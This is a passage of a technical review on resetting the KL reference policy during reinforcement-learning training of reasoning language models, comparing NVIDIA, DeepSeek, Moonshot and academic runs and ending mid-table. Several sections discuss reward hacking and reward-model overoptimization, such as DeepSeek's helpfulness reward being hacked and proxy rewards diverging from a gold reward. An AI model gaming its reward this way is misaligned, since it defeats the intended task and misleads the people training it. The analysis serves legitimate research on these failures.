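NVIDIA's researchers write that they reset the reference to "a more recent snapshot" of the policy. They don't say whether they took the snapshot before or after the scores fell, or whether they also returned the policy itself to an earlier version. Both details affect how to interpret the recovery in Run 2.

If NVIDIA copied the policy after its performance fell, the new reference was a degraded model, and the KL penalty initially held the policy close to it. The recovery would then have come entirely from further learning, which would be the strongest result in favor of the hard reset.

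They may instead have used a copy of the policy from before the damage as the reference, while training continued from the damaged policy. The KL divergence would then have started above zero, and the penalty would have pulled the policy back towards its earlier behaviour, though weakly at this β.

NVIDIA may instead have restarted both the policy and the reference from the earlier snapshot. Part of the recovery would then come from an ordinary rollback, which doesn't require a KL penalty. But the comparison with the extended Run 1 would be fairer, since both continuations could have started from the same healthy weights.

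The wording elsewhere doesn't settle it. The introduction to *Scaling Up RL* mentions a reset that "recovered coding benchmark performance after a sharp decline", which fits all of these cases. NVIDIA's ProRL v2 post calls the new reference the "current best checkpoint" in one place and the "current policy" in another, which are two different models after a decline.

Which checkpoint counts as best also depends on what the validation set tests. NVIDIA's covered competition mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and one logic puzzle about colouring graphs. A checkpoint that does well on these could have become worse in some other way, and using it as the reference would carry that change into the next stage.

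### Results

The trained model performed much better than the initial policy. The scores below are percentages from NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B*. The last column gives the gains that NVIDIA advertises in the abstract and introduction of *Scaling Up RL*.

| Domain | Initial policy | Trained model | Difference | Advertised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (six benchmarks) | 44.45 | 60.14 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
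| Code (six benchmarks) | 23.08 | 37.49 | 14.4 | 13.9 |
| Logic puzzles (Reasoning Gym) | 4.24 | 59.06 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| STEM (GPQA Diamond) | 15.86 | 41.78 | 25.9 | 25.1 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 44.05 | 66.02 | 22.0 | 18.1 |

The abstract and the body of the report give the same figure only for logic puzzles. For mathematics, the abstract gives 14.7 points and the body gives 15.7, which the model card's scores support. The body also gives larger figures for STEM and instruction following. NVIDIA doesn't explain the differences, which are too small to change the overall result.

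The largest gains came partly from learning the required answer format. On the logic puzzles, the initial policy kept putting its answers in a LaTeX box when the instructions asked for answer tags, so it failed even simple arithmetic. NVIDIA notes that the model learned the right format easily. Formatting may also have lowered the initial policy's score on GPQA Diamond, which is normally a multiple-choice test with four options. The initial policy scored 15.9%, while random guessing would score 25%.

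NVIDIA's engineers also used some of the benchmarks they later reported to guide the run. Their validation set included problems from AIME 2024, Codeforces, GPQA Diamond and IFEval, so every decision about when to reset could favour those tests. The model gained 19.6 points on AIME 2024 but 10.6 on AIME 2025, which was not in the validation set. Its lead over DeepScaleR-1.5B, a specialist mathematics model of the same size, was 7.9 points on the 2024 problems and 1.9 on the 2025 ones. These differences are only weak evidence of overfitting, because each AIME test has so few problems. Most of the improvement looks real, because the model also gained 21.6 points on Minerva Math and 16.6 on Olympiad Bench, neither of which guided the run.

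In programming, the model gained more on benchmarks close to its training data. Four of the six code benchmarks came from the same research project that supplied the training problems, and the model gained an average of 17.3 points on them. On the other two, HumanEvalPlus and LiveCodeBench, it gained 10.3 and 7.0 points.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the resets. NVIDIA's training covered more domains than that of the specialist models it used for comparison, and NVIDIA did not report a run of the same length with the same recipe changes but no resets. In a later post, NVIDIA wrote that after thousands of steps the gains from prolonged training shrank and performance sometimes got worse.

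NVIDIA evaluated only task performance. In addition to the benchmarks in the table, the model card reports results on three puzzle types outside the training mix, and the trained model did better on all of them. Neither document includes a test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests or avoids harmful answers, and the researchers don't describe looking for programs that pass tests without solving the problem. They monitored KL divergence during training but don't report how far the finished model is from the starting model.

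## Longer runs with and without resets

NVIDIA kept training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 1,000 more steps with regular resets, and then for several hundred more. A team led from Tsinghua University trained the same initial policy for more than 4,000 steps with no KL penalty, and therefore no reference policy to reset. The Tsinghua run did not break down, which suggests that long runs can stay stable without resets.

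### What ProRL v2 changed

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), the NVIDIA team behind ProRL v2, first published their account on 11 August 2025. They continued the earlier run from about 2,000 steps to 3,000 and cut the training length limit from 16,000 tokens to 8,000, so each step took much less compute.

ProRL v2 also dropped GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. It uses the REINFORCE++ baseline, which subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch. When one answer in 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer in a group that is half right. Under the new method, the single correct answer gets less than twice the advantage of each correct answer in the half-right group. NVIDIA says this avoids the instability that small groups cause. The change also keeps the reward and the KL penalty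 in the same proportion on every prompt, so a rare exploit no longer gets the extra boost from GRPO's division.

ProRL v2 also changes the KL estimate to half the square of log(π/π_ref), with the logarithm limited to between −10 and 10. Apart from that limit, its gradient on fresh samples is an unbiased estimate of the true KL gradient. The change matters most for tokens that the policy has made rare. When a token's probability has fallen from 90% to 0.009%, the new estimate pushes it back towards the reference with a strength of about 9β, compared with about 10,000β under the old one. If spikes from such tokens stalled NVIDIA's first run, the new estimate would have removed most of the problem even without a reset.

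NVIDIA kept a raised upper clip bound, now 0.28, to prevent entropy collapse, and dynamic sampling to reduce noise in the gradient. The new length penalty increases along half a cosine wave, from its lightest for a very short response to its heaviest at the token limit. NVIDIA turns it on and off in cycles, for example 100 updates on and 500 off, so that the model learns to be concise without settling into short answers. While the penalty is on, a longer correct answer earns less than a shorter one, so even training that optimised the reward exactly would favour answers that leave out caveats and warnings.

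NVIDIA resets the reference to the current policy every 200 to 500 steps, or when KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall. It says resets help prevent overfitting and free the policy from an outdated reference. Unlike the hard resets in the first run, these don't clear the optimizer state. The run still stayed stable, so clearing it isn't necessary for stability, at least with this recipe.

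NVIDIA's announcement shows the gains only in charts, but its later post, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, lists the scores. Between 2,000 and 3,000 steps, mathematics rose from 60.1 to 61.7, code from 51.4 to 52.0 and logic puzzles from 59.1 to 61.3. The first 2,000 steps had added 15.7 points in mathematics, so progress had slowed a lot. NVIDIA reports no version of the run without resets, and it changed too many other things for the gains to count as evidence that resets help.

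### The plateau after 3,000 steps

Progress then nearly stopped. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued the 3,000-step model in two ways. One continuation kept the ProRL v2 recipe, which includes periodic resets, with 16 responses per prompt. The other raised the number of responses per prompt to 512. Raising this number is the idea behind BroRL, or broadened reinforcement learning. The scores for the longest run, which lasted 419 steps, come from NVIDIA's post.

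| Extra steps | Responses per prompt | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 | 16 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 | 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 134 | 512 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 | 512 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 419 | 512 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The run with 16 responses, which NVIDIA describes as stagnating and then degrading, degraded only slightly. All three scores ended above where they started, and most of the late drop on logic puzzles came from one of eleven categories, algorithmic puzzles, which fell from 58.2 to 55.6. The run was stable but had mostly stopped improving, and resets did not restart the improvement.

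Liu and colleagues explain the plateau with a model of one update to the probabilities of a single token. Let Q be the total probability of all correct tokens. The change in Q is proportional to

(R_c − S)·(1 − Q)·C + (S − R_w)·Q·W + S·(Q·U_w − (1 − Q)·U_c)

R_c and R_w are the rewards for correct and wrong tokens, and S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. C and W are the sums of squared probabilities of the correct and wrong tokens in the sample. U_c and U_w are the same sums for the correct and wrong tokens outside the sample.

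The first two terms are never negative, because raising the probability of sampled correct tokens and lowering that of sampled wrong ones both favor correct answers. The last term can be negative, because when S is positive, the update lowers the probability of every token that the sample missed, including correct ones. A token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to the missed sums on average, where N is the number of samples. For a token with 1% probability, going from 16 samples to 512 cuts that contribution by more than 99%.

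The team also simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. With few samples per step, some correct tokens lost probability; with very many, none did. This supports larger groups, but the formula probably doesn't fully explain the plateau. Its harmful term is proportional to S, which should be fairly close to zero once the trainer subtracts the mean reward, as ProRL v2 does. The model also has no KL penalty, so it can't predict what a reset would do.

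A simpler benefit of large groups is that they find more rare successes, as in Runs 6 and 7 of the first run. For a problem that the policy solves once in 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 3% with 16 responses to 64% with 512. The share of generated responses that remained after dynamic sampling rose from 41% to 62%. Generation also became nearly twice as fast, going from 36.5 to 72.4 responses per second, because large batches keep the processors busier. The 62% somewhat overstates the share of useful responses, since a group with one success and 511 failures counts as fully useful even though most of those failures teach the model very little.

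The comparison is fair on computing time but changes more than the group size. BroRL used 128 prompts per step instead of 512, produced eight times as many responses per step and raised the learning rate to match. A higher learning rate alone might have helped a stalled run. After about 140 hours of training for each run, BroRL's success rate across more than 10,000 test problems was only 0.33 percentage points higher. The larger gain in code came at 394 hours, and NVIDIA has no equally long run with 16 responses per prompt to compare it with.

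### Running out of useful problems

Three months later, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), including several of the same NVIDIA researchers, offered another explanation in *Golden Goose*. They had the ProRL v2 model attempt each of its 136,000 training problems 16 times. Only about a quarter of the problems still produced both right and wrong answers. On the rest, the model always succeeded or always failed.

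A reset can't help with those problems, because they give the policy no reward signal and a new reference removes the only other influence on it, the KL penalty's pull toward the old reference.

Lu and colleagues built 700,000 problems from texts that a program couldn't check, such as textbook answers and proofs. GPT-5 removed some reasoning steps from each text and wrote plausible but wrong alternatives, and the model being trained had to pick out the original steps. Training the ProRL v2 model for another 1,100 GPU hours with these problems added raised its science and technology score by 3.48 points, compared with 0.13 points when training continued on the old data alone.

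Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), most of them from outside NVIDIA, found much the same thing in *RLVE*. They trained the ProRL v2 model on 400 programs that generate problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. Each program makes its problems harder once the model gets 90% of the hardest current ones right. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training with more than three times the computation. They used the *DAPO* algorithm, which in its standard form has no KL penalty, so the model probably started improving again without a reference policy.

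The strongest evidence that the supply of problems limits these runs comes from a different model. Lu and colleagues applied the ProRL recipe to Qwen-4B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, and its scores levelled off or fell after only 300 steps. From there, more training on the old data lowered scores by 0.79 points on average, while adding the new problems raised them by 2.27. The recipe had lasted for thousands of steps on a weaker model, but the stronger one presumably had less left to learn from the same problems.

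The two NVIDIA explanations are compatible. A problem that the policy solves once in 500 attempts will usually get no correct answer in a group of 16 responses, but probably will in a group of 512, so larger groups give the policy more problems to learn from in an old dataset. Adding new problems of suitable difficulty does this more directly.

### JustRL and the case against resets

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked whether small reasoning models need all these techniques. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model NVIDIA also started from, using GRPO with the same settings throughout. They used no KL penalty, length penalty, entropy bonus or dynamic sampling, but kept the raised upper clip bound, which they regard as part of any sensible baseline.

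| | ProRL v2 | JustRL |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes, with resets | None |
| Steps | 3,000 | 4,380 |
| Training problems | 136,000 in five domains | About 17,000, all mathematics |
| Responses per prompt | 16 or 32 | 8 |
| Estimated tokens | 280 billion | 140 billion |
| Average on nine mathematics benchmarks | 53.08 | 54.87 |

The initial policy averages 37.65 on the same nine benchmarks. JustRL beats ProRL v2 on seven of them, and the team estimates that it used about half the computation. Reward rose fairly steadily for more than 4,000 steps. The same settings also worked on a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenMath-Nemotron, whose average rose from 56.74 to 64.32 in 3,440 steps.

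Entropy also stayed healthy, moving between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training with no lasting trend. NVIDIA never reported a long run with the wider clip and no KL penalty. JustRL is such a run, and the wider clip was enough to keep its entropy from collapsing.

So a long run can be stable without a KL penalty or resets, at least in mathematics and at this size. This doesn't show that resets are useless when the penalty is kept. A run without a penalty has no reference that can become outdated, so JustRL and ProRL v2 differ in whether they use a reference at all. Measuring what resets add would also require a run with the penalty and a fixed reference. He and colleagues list reference resets among the techniques they did not test, and say they can't isolate why their recipe works.

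The scores also favour JustRL somewhat, because the comparison measures only mathematics, which is all JustRL trained on. NVIDIA's model also had to improve in code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. In NVIDIA's first run, the sharp fall was on programming problems and the endless repetition began when instruction-following data was added, so a run on mathematics alone might never have these failures.

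Two further runs of at least 3,000 steps show how easily additions to the simple recipe can lower its accuracy. With an added penalty for answers that approached the length limit, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. With a more forgiving answer checker as well, it levelled off at 45%. In both cases entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. He and colleagues suspect that many stabilizing tricks address problems that other tricks created. ProRL v2 has a different kind of length penalty, so its resets could be addressing a problem that the penalty created, but nobody has tested that.

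Only four of the nine earlier recipes that He and colleagues compare reset the reference policy. Three are NVIDIA's, and the fourth, STILL-3, dates from January 2025, several months before ProRL. The other five, including DeepScaleR and POLARIS, did not reset it.

Small experiments point both ways on whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. In the toy runs of *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed without a KL term that tied the policy to the latest sampling policy. But *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, in which the reward crashed to zero around step 900 despite a penalty at β = 0.001 and only one update per batch. The researchers attribute the crash to individual samples, which can still cause very large changes because the penalty limits only the average distance from the reference.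 They tried no other β on this setup, and a stronger penalty stabilized a related one.

### ARMOR and a new reference at the peak

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a recent reference can keep a good policy from getting worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *DAPO*, without a penalty, until its score on AIME 2024 peaked at 37% after 140 steps. After that, the training reward kept rising while the AIME score fell. They call this over-optimization, meaning that the model gets better at its training problems in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

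They then went back to the peak checkpoint, froze a copy of it as the reference and resumed training with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. With β at 0.1 or below, the score improved briefly and then collapsed anyway. With β at 1.0, the score stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference was worse, and performance deteriorated quickly.

The failure at β = 1.0 is a little surprising. In the exact solution, β = 1.0 still multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least 2.7 if its reward is one point higher than a wrong answer's, which would raise the success rate on a problem from 37% to at least 61%. But this holds only for problems in the training set, and a network can't make correct answers more likely without also changing the probabilities of many other tokens. The penalty discourages all of these changes.

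To see why weaker penalties failed, the team measured KL divergence in both directions after 100 steps. The penalty uses reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's responses rather than the policy's, so it is large when the policy rarely produces responses that are common under the reference. Raising β reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much less. The policy's responses were likely under the reference, but the policy had dropped many of the reference's other solutions.

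If the reference solves a problem by two methods equally often and the policy almost entirely stops using one of them, reverse KL is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty for losing that method is therefore less than a thousandth of a point of reward. Forward KL rises from 2.8 nats when that method's share is one in a thousand to 6.2 nats at one in a million.

Huang, Wu and colleagues blame the reverse direction of the penalty, which they say lets the policy settle on a few shortcuts, but this explains only part of the loss of methods. At the exact optimum, reverse KL preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers, so the loss must come from how training gets there. They also found the same pattern with two KL estimators, one of which, the usual estimate in GRPO, has a gradient that on average follows forward KL. A more basic problem is that both estimators use the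 policy's own samples. Once the policy has stopped using a method, that method hardly ever appears in a batch, so the penalty has few samples of it to act on.

The experiment resembles a single reference reset, since the reference becomes a copy of the trained policy and the KL divergence starts again from zero. But the team chose the copy after seeing the decline, and returned the policy to it as well. The first phase also had no penalty, so no old reference was restraining the policy. NVIDIA resets the reference so the policy can keep moving, while this team wanted the new reference to hold a good policy in place. Their result is discouraging for holding a policy in place, particularly because the smallest β they tried was ten times the one in NVIDIA's first run.

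ARMOR keeps the reference policy but drops the KL penalty. Each group of 16 responses includes one correct answer written by the reference, so the policy keeps training on solutions it might otherwise forget. The update also treats the responses as samples from a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger changes to tokens that the reference favours. ARMOR raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 37.1% to 43.0% in 200 more steps, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.0% to 48.1% in 220. The ARMOR team chose its checkpoints by AIME 2024 score, which inflates these figures somewhat, but AIME 2025 scores also rose, by 2.9 and 6.4 points.

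ARMOR also compares reset schedules with the rest of the method unchanged, which the NVIDIA runs did not do. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peaks than never replacing it. With a different base algorithm, QAE, runs with and without resets did about equally well. On Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting at every step brought quick early gains followed by a decline, which freezing the reference after 110 or 180 steps avoided. The best schedule thus varied with the model and the algorithm. These resets also changed which answers the policy learned from, so the results may not carry over to a KL penalty.

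## Resets on a fixed schedule at DeepSeek and Moonshot

NVIDIA's engineers first reset the reference policy when they judged that a run needed it. DeepSeek and Moonshot trained much larger models and reset the reference on a fixed schedule. DeepSeek replaced it every 400 steps, and Moonshot at every iteration of its algorithm.

### DeepSeek's 400-step interval

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, using reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient β of 0.001 and a run of 10,400 steps, with the latest policy replacing the reference policy every 400 steps. The run therefore had 26 stages separated by 25 resets.

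A step here is one policy update on 512 responses. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so each stage covered 25 rounds of sampling and about 205,000 responses. DeepSeek didn't mention clearing the optimizer state in the settings.

DeepSeek used the same β and the same interval for a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, but the list of settings for that run doesn't include the total number of steps. *DAPO* beat this run with half as many steps and no KL penalty. The baseline therefore had a KL penalty with a regularly reset reference, not a fixed one, but *DAPO* changed too many other things for the result to isolate the effect of the penalty.

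DeepSeek's researchers briefly explain that the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, so they update the reference to balance exploration against stability. They don't support this with a comparison run. In a related argument for GRPO's way of applying the penalty, they say that PPO's deductions from the reward add up over a long response, which may stop responses from growing. Resetting the reference in a PPO-style run would also relieve that pressure temporarily.

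DeepSeek's β was ten times the one in NVIDIA's first run, but it was still small enough that the resets should hardly matter according to the formula for the exact optimum. As in NVIDIA's run, the resets could have weakened the penalty's strong upward push on tokens that the policy had made rare. If DeepSeek applied its KL estimate token by token, as GRPO usually does, the larger β made that push ten times as strong.

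R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Performance jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The nearest resets came at steps 8,000 and 8,400, which supports DeepSeek's view that the longer limit caused the jump. The run shows that a large model can keep improving through 25 resets, but it doesn't show that the model would have stalled without them.

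### Language mixing in R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response. DeepSeek's researchers suspect the switching came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward covered only correct answers and the required format, so it didn't penalize mixing languages.

The KL penalty couldn't be relied on to make the reasoning readable here, because its first reference was a base model that nobody had trained to present its reasoning clearly. If that model already mixed languages on hard problems, staying close to it would have preserved the mixing.

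The penalty was also too weak to prevent a change that helped even slightly. Suppose the reference switches to Chinese at some point in one response out of 1,000, and the policy learns to do it every time. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.007 points at β = 0.001. A rise of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer is enough to offset that. After the next reset, the switch is no longer penalized, because the new reference also makes it every time.

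An experiment on a smaller model suggests that language mixing can grow during training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without a language consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of reasoning that belong to the target language. Consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The coding loss is only weak evidence that mixing helps a little, because any extra reward competes with accuracy. DeepSeek's description of the experiment gives no KL settings.

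For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek dealt with the problem through data and rewards.

1. DeepSeek collected correct, readable responses from R1-Zero to thousands of prompts. It used DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the question's language and tidy it, with people checking the results, and fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
2. It trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning with the language consistency reward. β was still 0.001, and the reference still changed every 400 steps.
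3. It sampled reasoning from the resulting model, discarded responses with mixed languages or long paragraphs, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, again with the language consistency reward.

Improving readability initially lowered accuracy. The model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024 after the first fine-tuning and 74.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning, both below R1-Zero. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek still lists language mixing as a limitation when users write in languages other than Chinese and English.

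Fine-tuning made the output of the reference model in the first stage of R1's training more readable, but DeepSeek replaced that reference after 400 steps. The language consistency reward still applied after every reset. In the smaller model, initial fine-tuning wasn't enough to keep the language consistent without that reward.

R1-Zero was trained with a weak KL penalty and regular reference resets, and its developers found its reasoning hard to read. This doesn't show that the resets caused the language mixing. Testing that would require a matching run with a fixed reference, which might mix languages just as much at β = 0.001.

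DeepSeek also ran into reward hacking when it trained with a learned model of helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning. That round kept most of the earlier settings, so the KL penalty was probably still in place, but DeepSeek relied on stopping early to limit the hacking. If the 400-step reset schedule also carried over, the reference was reset at step 1,600, about 300 steps after the preference rewards began, and the new reference included any hacking the policy had learned by then.

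### Moonshot's squared loss

Moonshot's method builds the reset into the loss. As *Kimi k1.5* (2025) explains, each iteration takes the current policy π_i as its reference and aims to maximize E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_i), with β written as τ in Moonshot's notation. With π_i as the reference, the usual closed form for the optimum π* gives

r − β·log Z = β·log(π*/π_i)

This equation holds for every response, whichever policy wrote it. Moonshot can therefore treat training as a regression problem. It samples responses from π_i and adjusts the policy π to minimize

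(r − β·log Z − β·log(π/π_i))²

The loss fits the policy's log probability ratios to the rewards. Responses with rewards above the baseline β·log Z should become more likely than they were under π_i, and those with rewards below it less likely.

Moonshot can estimate the baseline by averaging exp(r/β) over the sampled responses, but its researchers found that the mean reward r̄ also works well. The mean is a close approximation when β is large. If a quarter of the responses are correct, the mean is 0.25, while the exact baseline is 0.27 at β = 5, 0.48 at β = 0.5 and nearly 1 at β = 0.001. When the baseline is too low, the probabilities that would minimize the loss for each response separately add up to more than one, so training can only reach a compromise between them.

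With the mean as baseline, and after dropping a constant factor, each response moves the policy in the direction

(r − r̄)·∇log π − (β/2)·∇(log(π/π_i))²

The first part is an ordinary policy gradient that compares each reward with the group's average. The second penalizes large changes in probability by half the square of the log ratio. NVIDIA later used the same expression as the KL estimate in ProRL v2, but measured it from a reference that could be hundreds of steps old.

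At the end of an iteration, the updated policy becomes the reference for the next one. Moonshot also clears the optimizer state at the start of each iteration, because a new reference creates a different optimization problem. Asadi and colleagues gave the same reason for clearing it in Atari training. Every iteration of Kimi k1.5 therefore included what NVIDIA later called a hard reset.

Each iteration uses one batch of problems, so these resets are far more frequent than DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had reset the reference after every round of sampling, R1-Zero would have had 650 stages instead of 26.

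Moonshot kept the same loss for Kimi K2, again with the previous policy as the reference, and minimized it with the Muon optimizer. Its description of K2's algorithm omits the earlier instruction to clear the optimizer state, so Moonshot may have reset only the reference.

Efficiency is one attraction of this approach. In a post on the method, Xu, Lu and colleagues note that it can learn from responses that the current policy didn't write. Developers can then generate larger batches at once, which reduces the time per response spent on generation, the main bottleneck in this kind of training. Kimi k1.5 also saves time by continuing long responses that an earlier policy had started. Xu and colleagues were surprised to find little open-source work that implements the method. Huang and colleagues classify the method as an implicit form of reference reset.

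### Scheduled and triggered resets

The methods differ in what prompts a reset and in what else changes at the same time.

| Training run | When the reference changes | New reference | Optimizer state cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's first run | When scores fall or stall | A more recent snapshot | Yes |
| ProRL v2 | Every 200 to 500 steps, or when KL spikes or scores stall | Current policy or best checkpoint | No |
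| R1-Zero | Every 400 steps | Latest policy | Not mentioned in the settings |
| Kimi k1.5 | Every iteration | Latest policy | Yes |

If the policy is already getting worse when a scheduled reset arrives, the reset makes that worse policy the new reference. The KL penalty then pulls the policy towards its degraded version, whereas the old reference, which came from before the decline, pulled it back towards better behaviour. With DeepSeek's interval, a decline that begins at a random step enters the reference after 200 steps on average.

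How much this matters depends on β. Suppose the reference fails to end 1% of its responses properly, and the policy now fails to end half of its own properly. The divergence due to this fault is about 1.6 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.0016 points of reward, so a badly timed reset loses almost nothing on the exact objective. At β = 0.5, the penalty would be 0.8 points, nearly as much as the reward for a correct answer, and the old reference would be well worth keeping.

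If engineers reset the reference to the current policy whenever scores fall, they copy a damaged model every time, whereas a scheduled reset does so only if scores happen to have fallen before it. But engineers who reset after a fall know there is a problem and can go back to an earlier checkpoint instead. A trigger responds only to what they measure, so one based on mathematics scores wouldn't be set off by a model that starts mixing languages while still solving its mathematics problems.

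Under Moonshot's schedule, the KL penalty slows sudden damage to the policy but does little to resist gradual damage. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If the policy drifts in one direction in 100 equal steps, with a reset after each, the divergences add up to only about 1% of the final divergence from a fixed reference. For the same reason, the penalty does little to hold back a gradual recovery.

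Developers can offset more frequent resets with a larger β, at least in the idealized case where training solves every stage exactly. In that case, changing R1-Zero's schedule from 26 stages to 650 would require raising β from 0.001 to 0.025 to reach the same final policy. Readers therefore need β and the length of the run, as well as the 400-step interval, to judge how tightly the penalty constrains a policy.

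Huang and colleagues' proof that expected reward never falls from one stage to the next assumes that the policy reaches each stage's exact optimum. A stage that makes the policy worse breaks this assumption, so the proof can't predict whether the next reset will help a policy that is already declining.

A fixed schedule makes the effects of resets easier to study. NVIDIA's engineers intervened after bad scores, some of which would probably have recovered anyway. DeepSeek scheduled R1-Zero's 25 resets in advance. If DeepSeek published the training logs, researchers could get a fairer estimate of the resets' short-term effect by averaging the changes in reward, KL divergence and test scores from just before to just after each one.

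A schedule could also include a check before each reset, keeping the old reference if the current policy does worse on a broad set of tests. As NVIDIA describes it, ProRL v2 resets on a schedule and also when scores stall, but it has no rule for skipping a reset when the policy has deteriorated.

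## A summarization test of resets against a known true reward

The runs at NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Moonshot can't show whether resets worsen reward hacking, because their developers had no independent measure of the true reward during training. There is reason to expect that resets would, since each stage, if solved exactly, multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, argues that with an imperfect reward this build-up encourages hacking unless another term ties the policy to its first reference. But when Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on a task where they could compute the true reward of any response, resets raised the true reward for three of the four models they trained.

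### A gold model in place of human judges

The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring reward hacking with human judges takes a very large number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The policy trains against one of these smaller models, called the proxy. The gold model's score is defined as the true reward, so the researchers can track how the two scores diverge during training.

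In their runs the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs, and b is smaller for larger proxies. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero when d is e times larger, so a policy whose KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak has lost its entire gain.

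Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which changed how far the policy travelled along this curve but not the curve itself. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. If this also held for resets, a reset would only let the policy travel further along the same curve. But PPO's built-in limit on how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty towards the initial policy, and they didn't know why.

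They also considered repeated rounds of human labelling, with a new reward model in each round. Under their simplifying assumptions, the formula implies that k rounds multiply the best achievable gold gain by k, though they expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated such rounds with a gold model and found that improvements began to level off after three. Restarting the policy from the base model in each round was the most robust choice, but it left less room for optimization. Resetting the reference without a new reward model adds no new labels, so the argument for repeated rounds gives no reason to expect a gain from it.

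### Win rates with and without resets

Ackermann and colleagues used TL;DR, a task in which models summarize Reddit posts. Their gold model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model. They followed the same steps for each policy.

1. They fine-tuned a small language model on human-written summaries to get the initial policy.
2. They sampled 278,496 pairs of summaries from it, and the gold model chose the better one in each pair.
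3. They trained a proxy on these choices, starting from the initial policy's weights.
4. They trained the policy against the proxy with GRPO, either with a fixed reference or with a reset every 200 steps.

The scores below are the percentage of test posts for which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one.

| Model | Initial policy | Fixed reference | Resets | Difference |
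|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | +15.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | +16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | −0.5 |

Pythia 1B with resets even did better than Pythia 2.8B with a fixed reference. The baseline was reasonable, since the team tried six values of β for Pythia 1B with a fixed reference and five with resets.

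The gains are probably too large to be noise. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trained Pythia 1B on the same task with PPO and a fixed reference, and their three runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. By that measure, the small loss on Qwen2.5 1.5B is indistinguishable from noise. That model still had room to improve, because it reached 89.6% in the 2025 experiments when they also retrained the proxy during the run.

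The 2025 paper also includes an ablation that NVIDIA never reported. When the paper's method retrains the proxy, it moves the KL reference to the current policy and clears the optimizer state and PPO's value network, a second network that predicts reward. The ablation tests parts of this procedure separately on Pythia 1B, with one run each.

| Change to PPO | Win rate (%) |
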